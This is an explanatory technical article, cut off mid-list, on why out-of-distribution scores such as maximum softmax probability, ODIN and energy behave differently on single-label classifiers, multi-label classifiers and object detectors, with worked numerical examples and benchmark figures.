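# Why softmax and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection do not transfer to multi-label classifiers and object detectors

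## Classifiers, object detectors and what counts as unknown

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike anything in a machine-learning model's training data. In computer vision, the usual case is an object whose class is not on the model's fixed list. A standard model has no output for such an object and often returns one of the listed classes with high confidence. To detect such inputs, researchers compute an OOD score, which should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and compare it with a threshold. The best-known scores (maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy) come from work on classifiers that give each image exactly one label. Many vision systems instead attach several labels to an image or draw boxes around several objects. Whether the scores work for these systems depends on what the systems output and on how "unknown" is defined.

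If a model has learned to recognise cars, buses and horses, those are its known classes, and data showing only known classes are in-distribution. In a photograph of a street with three parked cars and a moose, the moose is an unknown object.

A single-label classifier returns one label for the whole photograph, most likely "car". The label doesn't show how many cars there are, where they are, or that there is a moose. A multi-label classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every class, so it might return "car: yes, bus: no, horse: no". The moose may raise the horse output a little, but it has no output of its own. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Here it should draw three boxes marked "car". *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two errors a detector can make with an unknown object such as the moose.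 It can draw a box around the object and give it a known class, such as "horse", or it can leave the object without a box.

### From logits to probabilities

All of these models compute a raw number for each class, the logit. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on input $x$, with $K$ classes in all. A single-label classifier usually converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

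$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The denominator contains every class, so the probabilities sum to one and a class can only gain what the others lose. A multi-label classifier usually applies the sigmoid function to each logit separately:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{1 + e^{f_i(x)}}$$

No other class appears in this formula, so the sigmoid outputs for car and bus can both be near one or both near zero. Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) note in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* that the sigmoid is itself a softmax over two logits, the class's own and a constant zero, so each label is compared only with a fixed "no".

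The difference shows up when every logit is low. If a close-up of the moose produces logits of −4 for car, −5 for bus and −3 for horse, the softmax gives horse 0.67, car 0.24 and bus 0.09, which looks like a moderately confident prediction of horse. The sigmoids give 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 in the same order, or "none of these". Adding 10 to all three logits raises every sigmoid above 0.99 but leaves the softmax output unchanged, because the common factor cancels.

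A single-label classifier does not have to use a softmax. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces the softmax of an ordinary image classifier with sigmoids and fine-tunes it to a similar accuracy, because a softmax forces some class onto every input, while sigmoid outputs can all be low at once. Whether an unknown object such as a moose does produce low logits depends on the training and has to be tested.

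### How a detector arrives at its boxes

A detector has to locate objects before it can classify them, and most of the complications in later sections come from locating them. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector often used in OOD research on object detection, is a good example. The numbers for the first three steps come from *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) and are for a photograph of about 1000 by 600 pixels.

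1. The network turns the photograph into a grid of features, roughly 60 by 40 positions. At each position it places nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. That makes about 20,000 candidate boxes.
2. A small network, the region proposal network, gives each anchor an objectness score (does this region contain an object at all?) and adjusts the box's edges.
3. Many of the resulting boxes cover the same thing. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it too much, which leaves about 2,000 proposals. Only the top-ranked ones go forward, often 300 when the detector is in use.
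4. A second network classifies each remaining box and refines its position. This part comes from an earlier detector, and *Fast R-CNN* (2015) specifies a softmax over the $K$ known classes plus one catch-all "background" class.
5. The detection threshold removes every box whose confidence is too low. Montoya and colleagues set it at the value that maximises mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors, on in-distribution test images.
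6. A last round of NMS clears away duplicates among the boxes that passed.

"Overlap" here means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Ren and colleagues also use IoU to label anchors for training the objectness score. An anchor counts as an object if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It counts as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The paper defines objectness as membership in "a set of object classes" as against background, and that set includes only the classes on the annotators' list. If a training photograph contained a moose and nobody had drawn a box around it, the anchors on the moose would be examples of background.

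The background class in the fourth step lets the detector's softmax assign probability to something other than the known classes, which an image classifier's softmax cannot do. But the detector learned this class from road, sky, walls and whatever else was unlabelled in its training images, and an unknown object such as a moose may not resemble any of them.

Other detector families classify boxes differently from Faster R-CNN. YOLO ("you only look once") is a family of fast detectors that predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) replaced the softmax with an independent logistic classifier, or sigmoid, for each class. Redmon and Farhadi had found the softmax unnecessary for good performance. The softmax also assumes that each box has exactly one class, which is wrong for datasets with overlapping labels, where the same box can be both "Woman" and "Person".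 For a dataset of 80 classes, YOLOv3 predicts 85 numbers per box: four for position, one for objectness and 80 for the classes.

Later versions kept the independent classes but eventually dropped the separate objectness score. A table of YOLO generations in *YOLO26* (2026) lists binary cross-entropy, the usual training loss for sigmoid outputs, for both YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. *Ultralytics YOLO26*, by Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), describes a dense output of 8,400 candidates per image, each with only four coordinates and one score per class. The class scores therefore have to distinguish a car from empty road as well as from a bus. By default, the model skips NMS and returns at most 300 detections.

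DETR, a transformer-based detector, also does not need NMS. It turns each of a fixed set of learned queries, typically 100, into at most one prediction. *A Survey of Self-Supervised and Few-Shot Object Detection* (2021) explains that training matches predictions to labelled objects so that duplicates do not arise. The original DETR trains its classifier with cross-entropy, the loss used with a softmax, according to *End-to-End Multi-Object Detection with a Regularized Mixture Model* (2022). *Deformable DETR* (2020), a widely used successor, replaced cross-entropy with focal loss, which puts more weight on hard examples, and raised the number of queries to 300. *Fear of Memorizing Objects* (2026), which adopts the same training objective, specifies that this focal loss uses a sigmoid. So YOLO and DETR-type detectors mostly use one sigmoid per class, with the first DETR as the notable exception.

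Detectors define the confidence of a box in different ways, which matters for OOD scores. Faster R-CNN divides a total probability of one among $K$ classes and background. Most current YOLO and DETR models give each class a separate probability, and these need not sum to one. In either case, an OOD score is computed only on the detector's final boxes, so an object without a box gets no score.

### An unknown image, a mixed image, an unknown object

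Papers use "unknown" and "OOD" for different things, and the street photograph gets a different verdict depending on which one is meant.

For multi-label classifiers, Wang and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains none of the known labels. A photograph of a moose alone in a forest is OOD, but the street photograph is in-distribution because it contains cars. Under this definition, the moose in the street photograph is irrelevant, and an OOD score that rates the image as familiar is correct.

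If a photograph contains both known and unknown objects, such as cars and a moose, a single score for the whole image cannot accept the cars and reject the moose. Such mixtures are probably normal outside the laboratory, and benchmark builders have trouble excluding them even when they try. The standard benchmark for OOD detection with object detectors assumes that no image in its "unknown" test sets contains a known class. Montoya and colleagues checked those sets by hand and found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. The dining tables were missed because the annotators had labelled the forks, pizzas and wine glasses but not the table underneath.

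With a detector, each object can be treated as known or unknown separately, so the moose is unknown whatever stands next to it, and the three cars remain known. It is still easy to confuse flagging wrong predictions with finding unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues observe that separate research communities have grown up around these two goals, with their own benchmarks and metrics. Suppose the detector labels a rubbish skip in the street photograph as a fourth car and draws no box around the moose. A score that flags the skip identifies a wrong prediction, but the moose remains undetected.

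Whether an object is unknown depends on the model's class list. A zebra is unknown to a model that learned only the class "horse", even though zebras look much like horses. If a model learned the class "person", a woman belongs to a known class even when the test set gives her a different label.

The definitions above do not count a known object in unfamiliar conditions as unknown. A car under snow, in fog or in a watercolour is still a car, and the correct output is "car". Researchers usually call this covariate shift, where the appearance changes but the classes do not, and reserve semantic shift for new classes. A confidence-based score cannot distinguish the two by itself, since fog and a new class such as moose can both lower the logits. A warning in fog might well be useful in a driver-assistance system, but under these definitions it is a mistake to label the foggy car unknown, and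 the experiments count it as one if such a car appears among the known items.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Most of the experiments report the same two metrics. Both take a pile of known items and a pile of unknown items, each with its OOD score, and measure how well the scores separate the piles. Suppose there are ten items, five known and five unknown, and a higher score means "more likely known":

| | Scores |
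|---|---|
| Known items | 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 |
| Unknown items | 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unknown items accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known items. Lower is better. With only five known items, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is 4. Two of the five unknown items, with scores of 7 and 5, also pass, so the FPR95 is 40%.

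AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known item scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. There are 25 known–unknown pairs here. The known items at 10, 9 and 8 each score higher than all five unknown items, the one at 6 scores higher than four, and the one at 4 scores higher than three. The known item therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%, compared with an expected 50% for random scores.

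FPR95 and AUROC can respond very differently to the same change. If only the lowest known score changes, from 4 to 0, the threshold has to drop to 0, every unknown item passes, and FPR95 rises from 40% to 100%. AUROC falls only to 76%. With hundreds of known items, a single low score would not matter, because 5% of the known items may fall below the threshold, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring known items.

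Comparing figures requires checking what each one counts as an "item". For a multi-label classifier, an item is an image. For a detector, it is a box that survived the detection threshold, so an FPR95 of 40% refers to 40% of the boxes drawn on the unknown test images. The detector may have drawn no box around many of the unknown objects in those images. Montoya and colleagues also point out that neither metric uses the labelled positions of the unknown objects. In the usual set-up, any box on an "unknown" image counts as an unknown item, whether it is on a labelled unknown object, such as a moose, or on something else, such as a skip.

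### The datasets

Five image collections recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Contents | Use in OOD experiments |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Everyday photographs, 20 object classes | Known classes for multi-label classifiers and for detectors |
| MS-COCO | Everyday photographs, 80 object classes, over 80,000 training images | Known classes for multi-label classifiers; source of unknown objects for detectors |
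| NUS-WIDE | 269,648 images with 81 concept labels for the whole image | Known classes for multi-label classifiers |
| BDD100K | Driving scenes | Known classes for detectors |
| OpenImages | A very large collection with many, partly overlapping labels | Source of unknown objects for detectors |

MS-COCO provides the known classes in some experiments and the unknown objects in others. When Wang and colleagues train a classifier on it, all 80 of its classes are known, and the unknown images come mainly from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When Montoya and colleagues train a detector on PASCAL VOC, the unknown objects, including zebras, bears and laptops, come from selected MS-COCO images.

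## How the softmax, ODIN and energy scores work on single-label classifiers

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), ODIN and the energy score all use the logits of a trained classifier and require no retraining. They differ in how they reduce the $K$ logits to one number.

### Maximum softmax probability

MSP is the softmax probability of the class that the classifier predicts:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

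Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline score. They did not trust it as a direct measure of confidence, because the softmax exponentiates the logits and so turns small differences between them into large differences between probabilities. A network rarely spreads its probability evenly, even when the input is nonsense. But they observed that the maximum probability tends to be lower for unknown inputs than for correctly classified known ones, and thresholding relies only on this ordering.

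Their main image experiment used a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. The unknown images were scene photographs and random noise, which MSP separated from CIFAR-10 test images with AUROCs of 95% and 97%. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUROCs were 91% and 88%. The raw probability can be misleading, since a small network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. The AUROC was still 90% because most real digits scored even higher.

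### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept MSP and added two steps. The first divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Liang and colleagues often used $T = 1000$, which pushes all the probabilities close to $1/K$. The small differences that remain follow a simple rule, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar f$ the mean of all the logits:

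$$\max_i p_i(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

At high temperature, the score ranks images by how far the top logit is above the average logit. At $T = 1$, it depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits. Suppose a photograph of a minivan produces logits of 9 for car, 8 for bus and −5 for horse, and a close-up of a moose, which belongs to none of these classes, produces 1, 1 and 3. The ordinary MSP is 0.73 for the minivan and 0.79 for the moose, so the unknown image wrongly scores higher. The minivan's top logit is 5 above its mean and the moose's is only 1.3 above, so a high temperature puts them in the right order. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in a real network. On a photograph of a dog, the cat logit was close to the dog logit, while the car and truck logits were far below. On an unknown image with one large logit, the other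 logits were close together.

The second step alters the image slightly. ODIN computes, for each pixel, which direction of change would raise the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

The network then processes the altered image $\tilde x$, and its maximum probability at temperature $T$ is the ODIN score. The alteration reverses a well-known attack on neural networks, in which tiny pixel changes lower the probability of the true class. For a small $\varepsilon$, it raises every image's score by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. Liang and colleagues measured larger gradients on known images than on most unknown ones, so the scores of known images rise more and the gap between the two groups widens.

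In the main experiment, a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with crops from Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, as out-of-distribution inputs. ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3%. For the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 67.8% to 17.3%.

For these results, Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using images that a deployed system would not have. They set aside 1,000 images from each unknown dataset and picked the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on them. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, but the procedure still needs some unknown images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modified the search for $\varepsilon$ to avoid this.

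ODIN's improvement also depended on how much the unknown images differed from the training images. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the remaining 20 as unknowns, ODIN reduced FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### The energy score

The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

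Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy as the negative of this quantity, so that familiar inputs have low energy, and then flip the sign to get a score that is higher for known inputs. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the score is usually a little above that logit. Its relation to MSP is exact:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = f_{\max}(x) - \log S_{\text{MSP}}(x)$$

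MSP depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on how large the logits are. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had almost the same MSP (1.0 and 0.99) but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) also points out that, because of the minus sign in the formula, if two images have the same top logit, the one with stronger rival classes gets a lower MSP but a higher energy score. That image therefore looks more out-of-distribution by MSP but less so by energy.

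Liu and colleagues tested the score on wide residual networks with six collections of unknown images. The table gives the average FPR95.

| Known classes | MSP | ODIN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 74.6% | 73.6% |

The paper is best known for lowering FPR95 by 18 points relative to MSP on CIFAR-10, but average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. AUROC fell on textures and house numbers, even though FPR95 improved. The benefit was therefore concentrated around the 95% threshold. Energy's main advantage over ODIN was convenience, since it needs no altered image and no tuning. Raising the temperature made it worse, so Liu and colleagues left $T$ at 1.

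### The three scores on the same logits

A classifier with the classes car, bus and horse might output logits of 9, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 8,103, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to about 8,113. MSP is 8,103 / 8,113, or 0.999, and the energy score is the logarithm of 8,113, or 9.00. The top logit is 5 above the mean. ODIN at $T = 1000$ divides that gap by 1,000, so the top class's probability is about (1 + 0.005) / 3, or 0.33500.

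| Logits (car, bus, horse) | MSP | ODIN without the pixel change | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident: 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 0.33500 | 9.00 |
| Uncertain: 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | 0.33367 | 3.41 |
| Confident, minus 6: 3, −4, −5 | 0.999 | 0.33500 | 3.00 |

All three scores rank the confident logits above the uncertain ones. ODIN's scores differ by only 0.0013, but a threshold can be set precisely enough to separate them. The effect of ODIN's pixel change can't be calculated from the logits alone because it depends on the network. If the change raised the car logit by 1 in the confident case and by 0.2 in the uncertain one, the ODIN scores would be 0.33522 and 0.33371, which widens the gap slightly to 0.0015.

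The last row shows the confident logits with 6 subtracted from each. MSP and ODIN do not change, but the energy score falls below that of the uncertain logits. Energy is the better choice here only if the overall level of the logits carries information about whether an input is familiar.

### Energy and the density of the data

Liu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to think it does. An ideal OOD score would be the probability density $p(x)$, which is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. The version of the paper that Liu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference turns the energy score into a density by exponentiating it and dividing by a normalising constant $Z$, the total over all possible inputs:

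$$p(x) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{energy}}(x)}}{Z} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log p(x) = S_{\text{energy}}(x) - \log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$ for images, but it is the same for all inputs, so it does not affect how they rank. By this argument, thresholding the energy is equivalent to thresholding the density.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the resulting density is that of the training data. Almost any function becomes a density if one exponentiates it and divides by the total. Ordinary training doesn't make this density match the data, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which don't change when the same amount is added to every logit. As *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes, that amount can be a different value $c(x)$ for each input. Adding it changes the energy score to $S_{\text{energy}}(x)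 + c(x)$ and multiplies the supposed density by $e^{c(x)}$ before normalisation. Two classifiers could therefore have identical predictions and training loss but imply very different densities. An ordinary classifier's energy score differs from the log density of the training data by an unknown term that training does not force to be the same for every input.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which had already derived a density from a classifier's logits, uses this freedom to train the network to fit $p(x)$ as well as the labels. This method, called JEM, ties the level of the logits to $p(x)$, which standard classifier training does not do.

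A later revision of the energy paper omits the equation for $\log p(x)$ and argues from the training loss instead, although its abstract still describes the score as aligned with the density. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$-f_y(x) + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Reducing the training loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Since the correct logit usually dominates the sum, the energy score of training images should rise overall. If we treat the logits as free parameters, a small training step changes the energy score in proportion to $p_y - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is never negative when the correct class is already the most likely. The loss includes no unknown images, so whether they get lower scores depends on how the network generalises.

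Experiments also give reason to doubt that density explains the energy score's success. In the published reviews of the paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one reviewer asked why energy worked so much better than JEM's $\log p(x)$, when the two formulas differ only by a constant. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as unknowns, JEM's density had an AUROC of 67%, against 91% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier and 89% for JEM's softmax probability. Training a network to fit the density did not make its density a good OOD score. The simpler explanation for energy's success is that known images tend to produce larger logits.

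Li, who co-wrote both the ODIN and energy papers, later took a similar view of the theory. In *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, Burapacheep and Li (2024) write that a standard classifier does not explicitly estimate the density and that many existing scores are heuristics. They instead fix the length of the network's internal feature vectors and assume a particular distribution of these vectors for each class. If the assumed distributions are right, a log-sum-exp score equals the log density of the features plus a constant.

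### Results on current benchmarks

The original experiments used small images, and many of the unknowns were easy to tell apart from the known classes. Newer benchmarks often use ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes. They also distinguish "far" unknowns, such as close-ups of textures, from "near" unknowns, which resemble the known classes.

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 16 existing scores on five combinations of network and known dataset, each with eight collections of unknown images. MSP averaged an AUROC of 79.2% and an FPR95 of 71.0%. Energy did better, averaging 80.6% and 66.3%, and MaxLogit, which is the largest logit, did about as well as energy. At the usual threshold, energy still accepts about two thirds of the unknown images on average.

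That comparison leaves out ODIN. *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026) includes it for several ImageNet classifiers and averages the results over five out-of-distribution datasets. Burapacheep and Li report results for far and near out-of-distribution data separately.

| Network | Unknown images | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | Five datasets | 67.1% | 68.2% | 80.5% | Hassan |
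| DenseNet-121 | Five datasets | 64.6% | 51.2% | 53.0% | Hassan |
| MobileNet-v2 | Five datasets | 71.3% | 58.7% | 61.6% | Hassan |
| ResNet-50 | Far (three datasets) | 51.5% | 44.0% | 38.4% | Burapacheep and Li |
| ResNet-50 | Near (one dataset) | 56.9% | 68.1% | 60.6% | Burapacheep and Li |

All values are FPR95. The best score depends on the network. Energy is close to the best on DenseNet-121 but clearly the worst on EfficientNet-b0. The best score also depends on the unknown images. On ResNet-50, energy is best on far unknowns and plain MSP is best on near ones. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 54.8% for MSP and 60.2% for energy on near unknowns, and about 35% for both on far ones.

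Most of these figures come from papers that propose a competing method, so they are not neutral tests, but they are broadly similar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a critique of the whole approach, found an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 ImageNet models and three unknown datasets, and above 60% for energy and MaxLogit too. The simple scores do have one practical strength. Yang and colleagues found that logit-based scores varied less across architectures than the more elaborate families they tested, some of which fell to chance level or below on transformers.

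### Four assumptions behind the threshold

Using any of these scores with a threshold on whole images relies on four assumptions:

1. **The labels exclude one another.** MSP and ODIN treat a second high logit as doubt about the first, which makes sense only if at most one label can be right. The density formula behind energy also adds up the labels as alternatives.
2. **One score can describe the whole input.** The image as a whole is either known or unknown.
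3. **The outputs are less confident on unknown content.** For MSP and ODIN, this means a smaller lead for the top class. For energy, it means lower logits.
4. **Every unknown input receives a score.** Something that never reaches the score cannot fall below the threshold.

A single-label benchmark satisfies three of these almost automatically. Each image has one correct label, counts as entirely known or entirely unknown, and produces a set of logits whatever it shows. The other, lower confidence on unknown content, depends on how the network behaves, and it sometimes fails even for single-label classifiers. An early example is the random noise that a classifier labeled as a digit with 91% confidence. On SSB-hard, a dataset of near unknowns for ImageNet, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ODIN and energy both accept about 77% of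 the images as known.

Yang and colleagues trace such errors to the classifier's last layer, which computes each class's logit as the dot product of the image's feature vector and a weight vector for that class. A moose whose features align strongly with the "horse" weights gets a high horse logit, even if the rest of its feature vector differs greatly from a horse's. In their experiments, the part of the feature vector perpendicular to the predicted class's weights pointed in a typical direction for in-distribution images of that class but not for out-of-distribution images. Adding this information to the energy score raised the average AUROC from 80.6% to 84.9%, so the features contained useful evidence that was missing from the logits.

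Object detectors usually compute the class logits of a box with the same kind of layer, so they share some of image classifiers' trouble with unknown objects. If an image classifier mistakes a moose for a horse, a detector may well do so too. It is therefore fairer to compare a detector's FPR95 with the roughly 40 to 80% that these scores reach on ImageNet classifiers than with the 4.3% from the original ODIN experiment.

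## Why softmax scores fail when labels are independent

A softmax suits mutually exclusive labels because it divides a fixed total of one among them. If a street photograph contains both a car and a bus, a multi-label classifier should give both labels a high logit. MSP applies a softmax to these logits, so the two correct labels have to split the total. With $n$ equally high logits, MSP cannot exceed $1/n$. Wang and colleagues put the average MS-COCO training image at about three labels, so a classifier that gave all three equally high logits would get an MSP of at most 0.33.

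Known images can therefore score too low. Unknown images can also score too high, because the softmax ignores the overall level of the logits.

### The level of the logits

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor $e^c$ cancels. This is called shift invariance. Liu and colleagues point out that MSP in effect first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, so the top logit always counts as zero, whether it started at 4 or at −3.

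Softmax discards the average level of the logits. For a single-label classifier this may lose little information, since softmax training does not control that level. If we treat the logits as free parameters, a training step raises the correct logit by exactly as much as it lowers all the others together, so their average stays the same. In sigmoid training, the loss for each label is $-\log p_i$ if the label is present and $-\log(1-p_i)$ if it is absent, and it depends only on that label's logit. Training on a COCO photograph with three of the 80 labels therefore pushes three logits up and 77 down. A logit of zero always means that the label is as likely present as absent, and a set of logits far below zero means "none of these", but applying a softmax removes that information.

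There is also an exact account of what the softmax computes from such logits. Suppose the sigmoid probabilities are correct and the labels are independent of one another once the image is given. The probability that label $i$ is present and all others are absent is

$$p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j) = e^{f_i} \prod_{j=1}^{K} (1 - p_j)$$

The product on the right is the same for every label. Dividing by the sum over all labels cancels it and leaves the softmax formula. So the softmax gives the probability that the label is $i$, given that the image contains exactly one known label. A photograph with two known labels or none violates this condition.

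### Two labels against none

Suppose a multi-label classifier has the classes car, bus and horse. The known image shows a car and a bus. The unknown image shows a rubbish skip, which looks slightly like a car, in an empty yard. The table also includes a photograph of a car alone for comparison.

| Image | Logits (car, bus, horse) | MSP | Top logit minus mean | Energy | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
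| Car and bus (known) | 4, 4, −5 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 4.69 | 4 |
| Skip (unknown) | −3, −8, −8 | 0.99 | 3.33 | −2.99 | −3 |
| Car alone (known) | 4, −5, −5 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4 |

The sigmoid outputs clearly distinguish the first two images, with 0.98 for both car and bus in the street and no more than 0.05 for any label in the yard. MSP nevertheless ranks the yard far above the street. By the formula above, the yard's score of 0.99 means only that if the yard contains exactly one known object, it is almost certainly a car. Under the classifier's probabilities, the chance of exactly one known object is about 5% for the yard and 4% for the street.

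The column "top logit minus mean" shows the quantity ODIN uses to rank images at high temperature, ignoring its change to the pixels. This quantity also ranks the skip first, but only narrowly. Adding a bus to the photograph of the car halves both MSP and this gap, because the higher bus logit raises the mean. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that follow-up studies attribute ODIN's success to the high temperature, which brings the softmax score closer to the logits. The resulting score recovers the differences between logits but not their overall level.

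ODIN's error here also depends on the small number of classes. With 80 classes, a second label barely affects the mean. Suppose the street photograph has two logits at 4 and 78 at −5, and the skip has one at −3 and 79 at −8. The gap between the largest logit and the mean is then 8.8 for the street and 4.9 for the skip, so ODIN ranks them correctly. MSP still ranks them wrongly, scoring the street 0.50 and the skip 0.65. If the classifier rejected the skip's other 79 labels more confidently, with logits of −12, the skip's gap would grow to 8.9. ODIN would then fail again, because the unknown image would look more familiar than the street.

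Energy and MaxLogit both rank the two images correctly by a wide margin because they retain the overall level of the logits. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit as the score. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of this maximum. Energy is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 4.4 for 80. In the example, the bus raises the energy from 4.00 to 4.69. The theory behind energy does not cover independent labels, but the formula still works here because large logits dominate it.

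A second high logit thus lowers MSP, raises energy and leaves MaxLogit unchanged. For single-label classifiers, it is unclear which response is best. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* found the lowest FPR95 with MSP on a ResNet-50d, with energy on a MobileNetV3 and with MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer. In these classifiers, a second high logit may mean that the object is unfamiliar or only that it is hard to classify. In the photograph of the car and the bus, the second high logit is a correct detection, so it should not lower the score.

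### ODIN's pixel change needs one class

ODIN's pixel change has a separate problem with multiple labels, because it favours a single predicted class $\hat y$. At high temperature, the direction in which it moves each pixel is approximately the sign of

$$\nabla_x f_{\hat y}(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \nabla_x f_j(x)$$

If the predicted class is "car", ODIN's change to the input raises the car logit relative to the average of all logits. That average includes the bus logit, so the change works partly against a label that is also correct. When the two logits are nearly equal, as in the street photograph, a tiny difference determines which one ODIN raises.

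One possible replacement is to push the image towards every label with a probability above 0.5, but the skip has no such label. Another is to alter the image separately for each label, which on COCO would take 80 altered images and 80 further passes through the network. Liang and colleagues justified altering the image by showing that known images have larger gradients for their one predicted class, and this evidence does not favour any of the replacements.

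Wang and colleagues adapted ODIN by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid for each label and altering the pixels to favour only the label with the largest output. Their score is the largest sigmoid after the change:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(\tilde x)/T}}{1 + e^{f_i(\tilde x)/T}}$$

A sigmoid always rises with its logit, whatever the temperature, so without the pixel change this version of ODIN ranks images exactly as MaxLogit does. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the two had identical or nearly identical results. Some may have been identical because the tuning chose the size of the pixel change from 21 values that included zero. Removing the softmax repairs ODIN but makes it essentially MaxLogit, so a good result for "ODIN" on a multi-label classifier may not be evidence about the original softmax version.

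Hendrycks and colleagues left ODIN out of their multi-label comparison because it relies on tuning for each source of unknown images. On single-label ImageNet, they combined it with MaxLogit, and the average AUROC rose from 87.2% to 88.8%. ODIN's change to the input pixels can thus still help a little when there is a single class to push the image towards.

### The first multi-label experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues knew of no earlier work on OOD detection with multi-label classifiers, so they built a test. They took a ResNet-101, a convolutional network pre-trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, replaced its final layer with two new layers and gave each label a sigmoid. They trained one network on PASCAL VOC and another on MS-COCO for 50 epochs. The networks recognised the known classes reasonably well, with a mean average precision of 89.1% on VOC and 72.0% on COCO.

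The unknown images came from 20 classes of ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues picked the classes by hand to avoid overlap with VOC and COCO. They also excluded the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to pre-train the networks. Eight of the classes are animals, such as dolphin, rhino and octopus, and twelve are plants and foods, such as sunflower, bamboo and croissant.

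The experiment compared MaxLogit with three alternatives that also need no softmax:

- LogitAvg is the average of all the logits.
- Local outlier factor (LOF) compares how densely an item's neighbours are packed with how densely the item itself is surrounded. Hendrycks and colleagues used 20 neighbours.
- Isolation forest splits the data at random and treats items that a few splits can isolate as unusual.

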